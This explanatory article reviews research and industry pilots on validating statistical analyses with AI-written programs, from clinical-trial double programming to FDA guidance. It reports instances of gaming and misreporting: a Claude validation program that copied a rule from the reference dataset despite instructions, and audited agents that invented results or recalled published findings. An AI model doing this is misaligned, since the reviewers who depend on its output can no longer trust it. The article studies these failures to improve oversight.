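One check is to see how much the answer depends on the rule. ICH's guideline on statistical principles, which PHUSE quotes, calls for this kind of check on missing values. Suppose 40 people on the drug and 36 on placebo certainly had a treatment-emergent headache. Another 9 on the drug and 2 on placebo had one that began in the month of their first dose, with no day recorded. The counts are 40 against 36 without the uncertain cases and 49 against 38 with them. Two matching programs would have produced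 only one of these pairs.

The check doesn't show which pair is right, so somebody has to ask the trial sites for the missing days or look for other evidence. For example, a record that a participant took a painkiller for the same headache on 4 November would show that the headache began before the first dose.

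## Does redoing an AI's analysis catch its errors?

The experiments with separately written programs used problems with known answers. In a real analysis, the data are messier and the instructions leave more choices to the analyst. Someone who wants to check an AI's result can run the same model again, use another model or ask a person. Researchers have tried all three on real data, and each exposes different mistakes.

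### Running the same model again

The easiest check is to give the same model the same instructions a second time. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much the answer changes. They used 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, split into 12 yearly files. The model had to combine the files, mark the reappointments, calculate each department's reappointment rate for each year, and run a regression to see whether the rate depended on the number of appointments.

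Cui and Alexander tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with two prompt styles and four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times. One model's temperature can't be changed, so only 42 of the combinations differ.

Runs with identical settings often gave different results, even at temperature zero, where a model should nearly always pick the most likely word. The estimated slope varied in size and sometimes in sign. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion.

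The runs diverged mainly in how they prepared the data. For example, 1.5% of the records don't name an organisation. One program might keep these records as a separate group when calculating the rates, while another might drop them, so the two regressions would use different rows. Programs also broke ties differently when sorting, so they counted different records as a person's first appointment. The prompts didn't settle these points, so the disagreements exposed gaps in the specification.

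Other behaviour did not vary between runs with the same prompts. When Cui and Alexander split the task into five prompts, Google's Gemini Flash 3 mishandled a file path and failed at the second step in all 40 runs, though a crash like this is at least easy to notice. It completed all 40 runs when a single prompt covered the whole task.

A pilot study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), found mistakes that were just as regular but didn't cause a crash. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with wet macular degeneration, which doctors treat with repeated injections. They withheld the paper and its R code to use as a reference. They ran the model in three modes: Chat, an ordinary conversation; Code, which writes and runs programs on the user's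 computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom.

In nine runs, three in each mode, the model received only short definitions of the outcomes and had to write and carry out its own statistical analysis plan. One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a chart. The published analysis of this outcome included 5,978 eyes, but all three Chat runs and all three Code runs included 5,794. Each program excluded the same 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality, such as "more than", where the published analysis also accepted the boundary value.

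A team that repeated the analysis in either of those modes would have seen a perfect match. Two of the three Cowork runs had the right number of eyes, so switching modes might have exposed the problem. But the team would have noticed only if it compared eye counts, because the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run, with or without the missing eyes.

When the researchers asked the model about the published study without giving it the data, it correctly reported 5,978 eyes, possibly with the help of a web search. Its own programs still produced 5,794.

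In nine more runs, the researchers supplied a detailed plan based on the paper's methods section. Eight runs finished, and seven of those had the right number of eyes. But all eight made a different mistake by putting the number of injections in the Cox model, even though the plan excluded it and included the reason.

The extra variable's effect on the results varied. In the published analysis, each additional five letters of vision at the start was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching 70 letters (hazard ratio 1.434). Four of the eight runs still came within 0.005 of that ratio. The other four were too low, and three of them, one from each mode, gave 1.260, 1.261 and 1.264. With a tolerance of 0.005, any two of those three would have matched each other.

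### Unstable choices and stable mistakes

Repetition can expose a mistake only if the model makes it in some runs and not in others. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in a share q of its runs. If the first run contains the mistake, the chance that a second run does not is 1 − q. The chance that at least one of five further runs does not is 1 − q⁵:

| Share of runs with the mistake | Chance that one repeat exposes it | Chance that five repeats expose it |
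|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the New Brunswick data, runs differed in how they treated missing organisations, so repeating the analysis a few times would probably have revealed the discrepancy. The strict inequality in the Chat and Code runs belongs near the bottom of the table, but six runs are too few to place it exactly, because a mistake that occurs in 80% of runs would appear in all six about a quarter of the time.

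The share q corresponds to difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with runs in place of programmers. Taking a vote among runs does not solve the problem, because runs that share a mistake can outvote one that avoids it, as in the circumcircle case.

Averaging many runs has the same weakness. When the reappointment rates in the New Brunswick runs differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always lower, so their average would also be too low if the human analyst was right. Cui and Alexander call such results different rather than wrong.

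They recommend running an analysis many times and using models from at least two companies. Repeats cost little and show which results depend on a choice the specification left open. But ten matching runs of one model show only that the model is consistent.

### Using a different model

A second model should expose mistakes that are habits of the first. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. The agents had to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. This is the experiment described earlier from *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*

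Immigration can mean the stock of immigrants already in a country or the flow of new arrivals. Claude Code put both in its main model to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. Codex used a separate model for each because the two are correlated. Both choices are defensible, but the coefficients measure different things, so the two agents' main results would not match even if neither had made an error.

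The agents' choice of countries varied less than the human teams' did. All 20 Claude Code plans and 19 of the 20 Codex plans kept to a group of 17 to 22 rich welfare states. Claude Code considered including Eastern Europe in only three plans, and Codex in none. In a random sample of 20 human teams, four included Eastern Europe and three more used every available country. Leaving those countries out isn't an error, but a team relying on these two agents would rarely have had a reason to discuss the choice.

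The final verdicts also suggest that a second model adds little when the first has no particular bias. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3 of its 20. From those counts, a Claude Code run and a Codex run would disagree 22% of the time, compared with 19% for two Claude Code runs and 27% for two Codex runs. Using a second model would therefore have produced about as much disagreement as rerunning the first.

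When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for the defensible result that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code found support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates barely moved, and the instruction mostly changed how it interpreted them. Codex found support in only 5 runs. If one Claude Code run had declared support, a second would usually have agreed (17 of the other 19 did), but Codex would have disagreed three times out of four. A second model was valuable here, provided that someone compared the written conclusions as well as the coefficients.

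### Telling errors from differences of method

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* used an AI auditor to separate invalid analyses from defensible ones. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu collected 4,946 runs by four models on three datasets, and fixed in advance the quantity each run had to estimate. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run, including code and output. It rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, an estimate of the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. The rejection rate was highest when the prompt encouraged the agent to find support for the hypothesis, but even with neutral prompts it was 23%. In early tests, some agents had recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data.

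The remaining runs still disagreed. In one dataset, a survey of American voters, the runs tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political label more closely. Some approved runs found a positive effect and others a negative one. They differed in the number of background variables, the type of regression and whether they combined election years. If two of these runs had been the production and validation versions in double programming, the programmers would have had to explain a discrepancy that wasn't caused by a bug.

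The auditor may have missed errors. Sonnet was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and as an analyst it had the lowest rejection rate, 18%, compared with 26–48% for the others. It may have been the best analyst, but as the auditor it may also have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes. Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such auditors an open question.

In reconciliation, a difference counts as a coding error only if one program breaks a clear rule. In the eye study, including the number of injections was an error because the plan excluded it. The 184 missing eyes are less clear. The London researchers count them as an error, but the short outcome definitions may not have specified how to handle eyes exactly on the boundary.

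More detailed written instructions make it easier to tell errors from differences of method. In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave the AI analysts one human team's documented method for analyzing a dataset on football referees and red cards, and the new estimates clustered around the human team's. When all the analysts use the same method, a result far from the others would be a good reason to look for a mistake.

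Alizadeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the two agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published paper on immigration. With the original code, both agents reproduced the estimates exactly in every run. With only the methods section, they got the sign and significance right for about 70–80% of the coefficients but almost never matched all the digits. Adding the published results helped some Codex runs match nearly all the coefficients, but others still matched almost none.

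They traced the remaining differences in sample size to four choices missing from the paper and its supplement. One was how to treat the income value 999,996, which the survey used to mark a missing answer. The agents' different guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. Redoing the analysis also exposed a misprint in the paper's table, which gave a coefficient two stars for significance when its key allowed only one. This mismatch remained even when the agents had the original code.

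### People checking published work

The largest comparison of people and AI on this kind of work comes from the Institute for Replication. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work. People in the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

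Each team received one published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and suggest further checks. Each event included two papers with errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. An error counted as major if it could affect the claim being tested, such as a wrong merge that changed the outcome variable.

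| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

The last row is calculated from the published overall average, 84.6%, and the differences between groups after adjusting for the teams' skills and software. The gap in that row between the human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance.

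The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. It isn't clear why. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have worked harder when they were solely responsible and left some of the responsibility to the AI when they had its help. Results also varied widely within each group, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the human-only average.

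Even the human-only teams missed nearly four-fifths of the known errors. But they were rerunning and reading the authors' code, so the experiment tested code review rather than double programming. Many of the errors were wrong merges, wrong sample restrictions and badly defined variables. A second program written from the paper might have exposed some of these without anyone spotting the faulty line, but the experiment didn't test this.

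The AI results in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, first released in January 2025, are out of date. The teams worked between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-led teams also had to do everything through ChatGPT, which made them slower and clumsier than a modern agent that can open files and run code directly. In 2026, Claude Code and Codex had no trouble rerunning the original code for the immigration paper, but that was only one paper, and rerunning code is much easier than noticing what is wrong with it.

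Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, came closer to double programming because their AI analyst wrote new code. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 one claim from each of 180 published studies, along with the paper and a dataset but not the original code. The model analysed each claim five times. The researchers converted the results to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation.

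The model produced a usable result for 169 studies. Its average effect was within 0.05 of the published one in 24% of them and within 0.20 in 50%, and it reached the published conclusion in 80%. Results with GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 were similar or slightly better. Some of the gaps were unavoidable because the model had to use data from a later replication when a study's original data were unavailable.

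For 82 of the studies, human researchers had already reanalysed the same claims:

| | AI | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 of the published one | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion as the published study | 95% | 83% |

This doesn't make the AI more accurate, because the human reanalysts were free to choose their own methods and a published result can be wrong. The AI's effects had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' effects, compared with 0.46 with the published ones. Using a person to check the AI on such loosely defined claims would probably have produced many mismatches, with no easy way to tell which came from errors.

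Surprisingly, removing the methods section made no difference. The model came within 0.05 of the published effect in 24% of studies when it had the full paper, 24% when it had everything but the methods section, and 22% when it had only the abstract. A validating version that makes little use of the methods can't test whether the production version followed them. But Holtdirk and colleagues asked the model for one reasonable analysis of the claim, not the paper's own analysis, so it might have followed the methods more closely if they had told it to.

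They also found the same error in nine runs. Each time, the agent ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five observations, got a test statistic of 15, and reported it as a z-score. With five observations, 15 is just the highest possible value of the statistic (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). A z-score of 15 would be overwhelming evidence, and converting it gave an effect size of about 40,000. Comparing two runs with this error would not have revealed it, because their results would have matched. The researchers caught it because they had decided in advance to inspect any effect larger than 10. A limit of this kind is easy to add to double programming, but it only catches absurd values, so it would not have flagged the figure of 5,794 eyes.

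A person and a model can also make the same omission. The London researchers found that the published R code they were using as their reference did not group the eyes by patient, the same kind of mistake as treating repeated blood pressure readings as if they came from different people. None of the AI runs grouped the eyes either, although the model had not seen the code, so comparing the analyses would not have revealed the omission.

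### When one model writes both the program and its tests

Programmers often ask an AI model to write tests for its own code, but the model may build the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose it writes a program that calculates a 95% confidence interval for average vision and treats every eye as a separate patient. It then writes a test that simulates 1,000 datasets with a known average and counts how many of the intervals contain it. If the test simulates only one eye per patient, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true average, and the program will pass despite its error.

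The test would expose the error only if its author simulated two eyes for each patient. If the correlation between a patient's eyes is 0.5, the true variance of the average is 1.5 times the variance the program uses. The intervals are therefore too narrow by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, and only about 89% of them would contain the true average.

The usual remedy is to divide the work between separate sessions. One writes the program from the specification, and another writes the tests and simulated data from the same specification without seeing the program. Before either session starts, a person sets the conditions for passing, such as "between 94% and 96% of 10,000 intervals must contain the true value", so that nobody can relax them when the program fails.

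Two sessions of the same model may still both fail to account for a patient's second eye. Using a different model for the tests may help, and so would a line in the specification requiring simulated patients with two eyes. The sessions must also stay separate while someone fixes the program. In a comment on *He fit the same statistical models with three different software*, a reader reports that passing solutions between coding agents sometimes brings them closer to consensus. After that, the agents' agreement is no longer an independent check.

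### How to measure detection directly

None of these six studies put known errors into an analysis and then counted how many a separately written second version exposed. The Institute for Replication's experiment came closest, because its organisers knew about some of the errors in advance, but the teams did not write second versions.

A suitable experiment could start with datasets from several finished trials, along with their specifications and production programs. Researchers would make many copies of each program and plant one error in each copy, so that no error could hide another. Some copies would stay correct. The kind of error matters:

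| What the researchers plant | Example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A random slip in the program | Reading the wrong column | Whether the comparison works at all |
| A mistake that AI models often make | "More than" instead of "at least" | How often the second version shares the habit |
| A wrong rule in the specification | The wrong date for a partial record | How often anyone questions a clear instruction |
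| A gap in the specification | No rule for partial dates | How often two versions fill it differently |
| Nothing | A correct program | How many false alarms the check causes |

An experiment with only random slips would overstate how well double programming works, because a second programmer seldom repeats those slips. The second row is a harder test. If researchers had planted the strict inequality from the eye study, only two of the nine runs in which the model wrote its own plan would have exposed it, both in Cowork mode.

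The researchers could also use the errors that occur naturally when AI agents write the production programs, so they wouldn't have to guess which mistakes are typical. Because the reference may be wrong too, a statistician would judge each difference without knowing which version was the reference.

The same model, a different model and a human programmer would then each write a second version from the specification. A human reviewer would get as many hours to read the original code as the programmer gets to write a new version, to show whether rewriting a program catches more errors than reviewing it. For each check, the researchers would count the errors exposed by the first comparison and the errors the team then corrected in the program that contained them. Comparing the two counts would show how many errors survive because someone changes the wrong program to make the outputs match.

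Estimating a detection rate of around 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors, or more if errors in the same dataset tend to go undetected together. This would take less work than it might seem, because the second programmer never sees the production program, so one validating version can be compared with every faulty copy made from the same specification. Only errors planted in the specification would need a new version each time. Testing code reviewers would take more work, because they would have to read each faulty program separately, and after the first few they would know what to look for.

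## How are AI and human programmers paired in regulated statistics?

Nobody has published an experiment like that on trial programs, but drug companies and their suppliers are already using AI to write production versions, validating versions or both. The pairing affects which mistakes the two versions are likely to share:

| Production version | Validating version | Independence that remains | Who answers for the work | Rough cost for five datasets |
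|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Separate code and personal habits | Both programmers | 6–10 days |
| Human | AI | Separate code, and habits from different sources | Production programmer, and the person who runs the AI check | 4–6 days |
| AI | Human | Separate code, and habits from different sources | The programmer who finishes the AI's draft, and the validating programmer | 4–6 days |
| AI | Second session of the same model | Separate code only | Human reviewer | Up to 2 days |
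| AI | Different model | Separate code, and partly different habits | Human reviewer | Up to 2 days, plus the work of approving a second supplier |

The time figures are rough calculations based on Yan and Zhang's estimate that validating five datasets by hand takes three to five days, and on the assumptions that writing the production version takes as long and that an AI version takes up to a day of someone's time. Yan and Zhang timed the AI version at about an hour and a half, but they give about a day in their conclusion. None of the figures includes time for reconciliation.

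None of the pairings helps with a specification that is clear but wrong.

### One person and one model

If a person writes the production version and AI writes the check, the company doesn't have to change its production process. The reported numbers come from code that a person wrote and can explain to an inspector. A mistake in the AI's version usually causes only a false alarm that takes time to investigate, but it can make the reported numbers wrong if someone changes the correct version to match it.

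In the reverse pairing, AI drafts the code that produces the reported results. *Utilizing AI for Automated Conversion of ADaM™ Specifications to R Code*, by Ehmann and Offenbecker, describes this arrangement at the drug company GSK. A language model drafts R code from the specification, and the production programmer tests and corrects it one piece at a time. That programmer is the "single responsible owner" of the result. A separate quality-control programmer then checks the dataset and may not reuse the draft, the production programmer's prompts or the model's replies.

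An owner who didn't write the code may not fully understand it. GSK designed the process partly for programmers with little or no R experience. They can check a derived date against the specification, but they may not notice a join that returns four rows where a SAS merge would have returned two. The validating version therefore matters more when the owner doesn't know R well.

This pairing can also change without anyone recording it. Ehmann and Offenbecker allow the QC programmer to use the same code generator, as long as the programmer starts from scratch. The tracker would then list two people even though two sessions of one model had drafted the code.

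Ehmann and Offenbecker also recommend a standard prompt template, which works like a second specification that both programmers share. Their example has the model convert dates with a function from the R package admiral. If both programmers used this template and the specification had no rule for partial dates, both versions would probably follow the function's default and leave those dates blank. A tracker could reveal the problem if it listed each version's model and template as well as its programmer.

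### Two AI versions and a reviewer

Yan and Zhang propose using two sessions of one model, with a person reviewing the work. They describe the human reviewer as the "genuinely independent" part of the process because the two sessions share weights.

As in ordinary code review, however, a reviewer is less independent than a second programmer. Someone who has just approved one session's reading of a rule is likely to accept the same reading from the other session. Using a different reviewer for each version would avoid this but take more staff time.

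Using two different models should remove some of the shared habits, though the correlations measured earlier suggest that many would remain. None of the industry projects described here tests this pairing. A drug company would also have to approve a second supplier to handle confidential trial data.

### How the Merck test worked

Yan and Zhang work at Merck, but their paper gives their own views, not the company's. They built a system for the validating side of double programming and tested it on the public Alzheimer's trial described earlier, which compared a placebo with two doses of a drug. Claude had to rebuild five analysis datasets containing 51,294 records.

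Software first checks how complete the specification is and how complicated its rules are, then determines whether the dataset needs extra human review. Before writing any code, Claude writes an outline that Yan and Zhang call a trace tree. For each variable, the outline lists the relevant part of the specification, the source data, the calculation, special cases and anything unclear. The entry for treatment start date, for example, notes that the rule for partial dates is missing.

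A person reads the outline, corrects it and settles the flagged questions. Claude writes the program only after this review, in Python, with comments linking the code to the outline. This order lets the reviewer judge a plan in plain language instead of working out what the code is meant to do. The code may still depart from the plan, so software also checks the program's output and scans the code for violations of programming rules.

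The outlines had 138 entries and flagged 11 ambiguities. Human review took 46 of the 84 minutes:

| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Average match with the reference | Lowest match for any variable | Ambiguities flagged | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 254 | 27 | 99.6% | 93.7% | 6 | 15 minutes |
| Adverse events | 1,191 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 2 | 8 minutes |
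| Time to event | 254 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 5 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 0 | 8 minutes |
| Cognitive scores | 12,463 | 6 | 97.1% | 90.9% | 2 | 10 minutes |

The average match is high, but some variables have large gaps. In the cognitive scores, the visit number matched in 90.9% of records, so about 1,130 records had a different visit from the reference. Across all five datasets, about 3,600 values differed, in 11 of the 54 variables compared.

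The system also ran 13 logical checks, such as whether anyone's treatment ended before it started. All 13 passed despite these differences.

### The program that read the answer

One of Claude's programs took the rule for grouping small trial sites from the reference dataset, even though Claude had noted in its outline that the rule was missing.

In their prompt template, Yan and Zhang told the model to flag ambiguities and not to invent rules or refer to production code or outputs. These instructions didn't prevent the copying. The program could open the reference dataset during the test because Yan and Zhang had not set up their planned barrier between the two sides.

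A value copied from the reference counts as a match, so the comparison could not have exposed the copying. An automated scan of the code flagged it as one of 207 findings. It was the only one the software rated high severity, and most of the others concerned matters such as overly long functions. Blocking access to the production files is safer than relying on a scan, because the program then has nothing to copy.

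### What the Merck numbers show

Yan and Zhang measured how often Claude's version agreed with a correct answer. They didn't plant errors in a production version and count how many the comparison exposed, so their match rates don't show what share of errors it would catch.

Whether a person or Claude writes the production version matters for the 16 participants whose baseline weight disagreed with the reference, apparently because the specification didn't make clear which visit to use. If a person had written a correct production version, the comparison would have listed 16 false alarms. If another Claude session had written it and chosen the same wrong visit, the two versions would have agreed on 16 wrong weights. The test can't show how often two sessions would make the same mistake, because it included only the validation program and not the production program it would be paired with.

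The trial's data and finished datasets are public, so Claude may have seen them, or programs that build them, during training. Yan and Zhang don't list this among the threats to the test's validity, but they do warn that they used one trial, one model and unusually good specifications. They also compared only 27 of the 49 variables in the participant dataset, so the 99.6% figure doesn't cover the other 22.

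They say the outlines had flagged the cause of every remaining mismatch, but their counts show no flags for the laboratory data, where about 1,400 values differed in the column that marks results as low, normal or high. They attribute this to different labels, such as "N" in one version and "NORMAL" in the other. That would normally affect almost every row, and only 4% differed, so there may be another cause.

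Human review didn't prevent the mismatches either. A person spent about 10 minutes on the outline for the cognitive scores, and the program still assigned 9% of the records to a different visit. Yan and Zhang write that the specification grouped visits differently from their "initial interpretation", which sounds more like a misreading of the specification than a gap in it. The reviewer spent an average of 20 seconds on each entry in the outlines, which may be enough for a participant's sex but is very little for a rule about which visit counts.

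The test shows that a current model can produce a nearly complete validating version in a morning, and that an outline can expose gaps before anyone writes code. Yan and Zhang recommend that companies run the system alongside ordinary validation to gather evidence before relying on it.

### Johnson & Johnson's R assistant

*Next-Gen Statistical Programming* (Rothe, Kalappurakal and Liu, 2026) reports a larger test at Johnson & Johnson that used AI on the production side. The AI assistant drafts R code for tables, listings and graphs. It starts from a mock-up of the output with notes on the calculations, identifies the variables it needs, and writes a plan and then the code. A programmer approves the work at set points.

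Nine experienced programmers used the assistant to recreate outputs from nine completed trials. They made 329 attempts and compared the results with outputs the company had already validated. In 55 attempts (17%), the code produced nothing they could score for accuracy. Accuracy improved when the programmers asked for corrections. The assistant did best on listings, then graphs, then tables.

That improvement depended on having the right answer. A programmer who saw a wrong count could tell the assistant to fix it, but in a new trial nobody would know the count was wrong. First attempts are therefore a better guide to new work than later ones.

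Rothe and colleagues also report large savings in time:

| Output | With the assistant | By hand, as estimated by the programmers | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 73% |
| Table | 0.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 59% |
| Listing | 0.7 hours | 1.3 hours | 46% |

The two columns cover different amounts of work. The programmers stopped timing when they received the code, before they ran it and checked the output, but their estimates for manual work covered the whole job. Rothe and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective.

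Even if the savings are accurate, they apply only to the production version. If a second programmer also needed 2.2 hours to validate a table by hand, the total would fall from 4.4 hours to 3.1, a saving of 30% instead of 59%. Johnson & Johnson has kept its existing validation process, in which the amount of checking depends on the risk.

The current assistant pauses for approval six times, up from two in the tested version. Rothe and colleagues added the extra pauses mainly because of the trouble with tables. These pauses may improve accuracy, but they also take up programmers' time, so the test results may not apply to the current version.

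### Systems that replace the second version with checks

Some suppliers want software to do most of the checking. In *AI-Powered Multiple-Agent Pipeline for Automating ADaM Dataset Generation*, Liu and Ci (2026) describe a system from their company, Yesod AI, that divides the work between several agents. One looks for unclear rules in the specification and suggests clearer wording for a programmer to approve. Another writes code for each variable, and a third runs it. If the code crashes, the agent that wrote it receives the error message and tries again.

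The system then checks the number of records, the type and length of each variable, and the pattern of missing values. Nobody writes a second version, although Liu and Ci say that this process "mirrors" independent programming. A plausible but wrong baseline would pass these checks, as it would pass the format checks described earlier.

Their example of a clearer rule also leaves a gap. The original was a garbled instruction to find the first time a participant took the drug. The agent rewrote it to use the earliest recorded start date and time, and to leave the variable blank if the participant had no dosing records. The new rule is easier to follow, but it doesn't cover a record with only a month and a year, the same gap Claude flagged for treatment start dates in the Merck test. If a human validator worked from the rewritten rule, any misreading that the agent introduced and the programmer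 approved would end up in both programs.

Metadata-driven generation depends less on a language model's judgement. A team describes each table in a structured form, and software uses the description to choose and fill in standard code. Maripally's *From Automation to Audit-Readiness* describes atlas, a system that produces SAS programs this way. A team can test the standard code once and reuse it, which is harder to do with a model that may write a different program each time. But a wrong entry in the description still produces a wrong table, and faulty standard code can affect every table that uses it.

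Maripally, of the research firm Cytel, would keep full double programming for high-risk results and rely mainly on automated checks for low-risk ones. This approach closely resembles the risk-based schemes described earlier.

### Measurements and company claims

Few of these projects come with measurements:

| Source | What they measured | What they claim without supporting data |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and Zhang, Merck | Agreement with reference datasets from one trial, and the approximate time for each stage | That the outlines had flagged the cause of every mismatch |
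| Rothe and colleagues, Johnson & Johnson | Accuracy in 274 scorable attempts, and time until the code arrived | A saving based on programmers' estimates of manual work |
| Ehmann and Offenbecker, GSK | No figures | "Notable improvements" in speed |
| Liu and Ci, Yesod AI | No accuracy figures or sample size | Over 80% less programming time |
| Maripally, Cytel | No figures | "Significant reductions" in manual programming |
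| Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Next Frontier of Statistical Programming*, Clinvia | One worked example | Programming 25–40% faster |

Lee and Lee's example shows how easily a completed run can be mistaken for a validated one. They asked an agent to write R programs for three SDTM datasets and run the one for participants' basic details. That program crashed because of a wrong column name, which the agent found and fixed. The fix was useful, but Lee and Lee don't report comparing the finished dataset with a correct one.

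None of the six papers gives a detection rate. The savings aren't comparable with each other because some apply to a first draft and others to a whole stage of work.

### What FDA asks for

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is nonbinding draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA asks them first to state the question the AI will help answer, and then to define the "context of use", which covers what the model will do, how they will use its output, and what other evidence will help answer the question.

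Next, the sponsor assesses the risk from two factors. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the AI compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do.

In one of FDA's examples, AI inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the contents of a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low. FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

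The sponsor then writes a credibility plan, setting out how it will show that the model is good enough for this use. The plan can cover the model's inputs and outputs, design, training data and performance tests. Higher risk calls for stricter tests and more detail. The sponsor carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

The vial example suggests how a second version of a program might count in a trial, although FDA doesn't discuss this case. If AI writes the program for the main result and a person writes a validating version, the answer would depend less on the AI. The consequence of a wrong answer would still be high, because FDA wants sponsors to judge that consequence without considering how they use the model. A second session of the same model should count for less than the manufacturer's measurements, since it may repeat the first session's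 mistake.

### Does the guidance cover AI-written code?

It is debatable whether FDA's guidance covers AI-written analysis code, and neither of its two worked examples involves analysis code. The guidance excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, as long as that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. An AI-written program that calculates a trial's main result can clearly affect reliability, so there is good reason to treat it as covered.

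The opposing argument is that the program produces the result, not the model. Once Claude has written the program, it can run without Claude, and a person can inspect and test it like any other. Much of the suggested plan is also hard to apply, because a sponsor using a commercial model may know little about its training data. FDA does say that some parts of the plan won't apply to every model.

An AI-written validating version is harder to classify because its output never appears in the report. But if it replaces a human check, the sponsor is relying on it to show that the result is correct, so it would be hard to dismiss as a convenience. FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is covered.

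Among industry writers, Maripally says that no formal guidance governs AI-generated code, while Finnemeyer and Phares say that the draft gives "much-needed structure" to the validation of AI models. They can both be right, because guidance on validating a model doesn't necessarily explain how to validate a program that the model wrote. Finnemeyer and Phares's working group plans to study whether regulation makes it harder to use AI for QC.

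Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*, reports that soon after the draft appeared, companies wanted FDA to address generative AI and the division of responsibility between sponsors and outside vendors. Under ICH's guideline, a sponsor that buys a system like Yesod AI's still has to ensure quality control of the analysis.

### Has FDA finalised the guidance?

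FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance. In mid-2026, FDA still called it a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. The page also lists ten principles for using AI in drug development, which FDA officials wrote with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026. Companies can consider these principles, which are not detailed rules for trial programs.

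RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre has added AI to its list of planned guidance for 2026. In November, FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, as a key priority.

Leadership changes at the FDA could slow this work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left by late July. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

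The UK MHRA's 2012 guide predates language models that could write a trial analysis, so a sponsor that wants to use an AI validator has to provide its own justification for the method. Yan and Zhang suggest recording the model version, the prompt templates and the code review rules in the statistical analysis plan.

### Should a person still write the second version?

The best reason to keep a human validator is that a person has different experience from the AI and so tends to make different mistakes. A programmer who has worked on Alzheimer's trials may remember how an earlier team grouped the visits and question the rule in the new specification. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each rule has little time to make that comparison.

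Writing a program also forces the programmer to make every decision in it. A reviewer can approve "take the last value before treatment" without thinking about a reading with no recorded time, but a programmer has to handle that reading somehow, even if wrongly.

Human validators also keep the skills they need to judge AI code. Rothe and colleagues argue that reviewing AI drafts teaches programmers R. That may well be true, but programmers who are still learning R from the drafts are not yet the best people to find mistakes in them.

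The case for having AI write the second version is strongest where there would otherwise be none. For low-risk tables, many teams rely on review or automated checks alone. An AI version adds a fresh calculation at little cost, and its errors matter less because a person's work still supports the main results. Teams could spend the days saved on checking the specification or the primary outcome.

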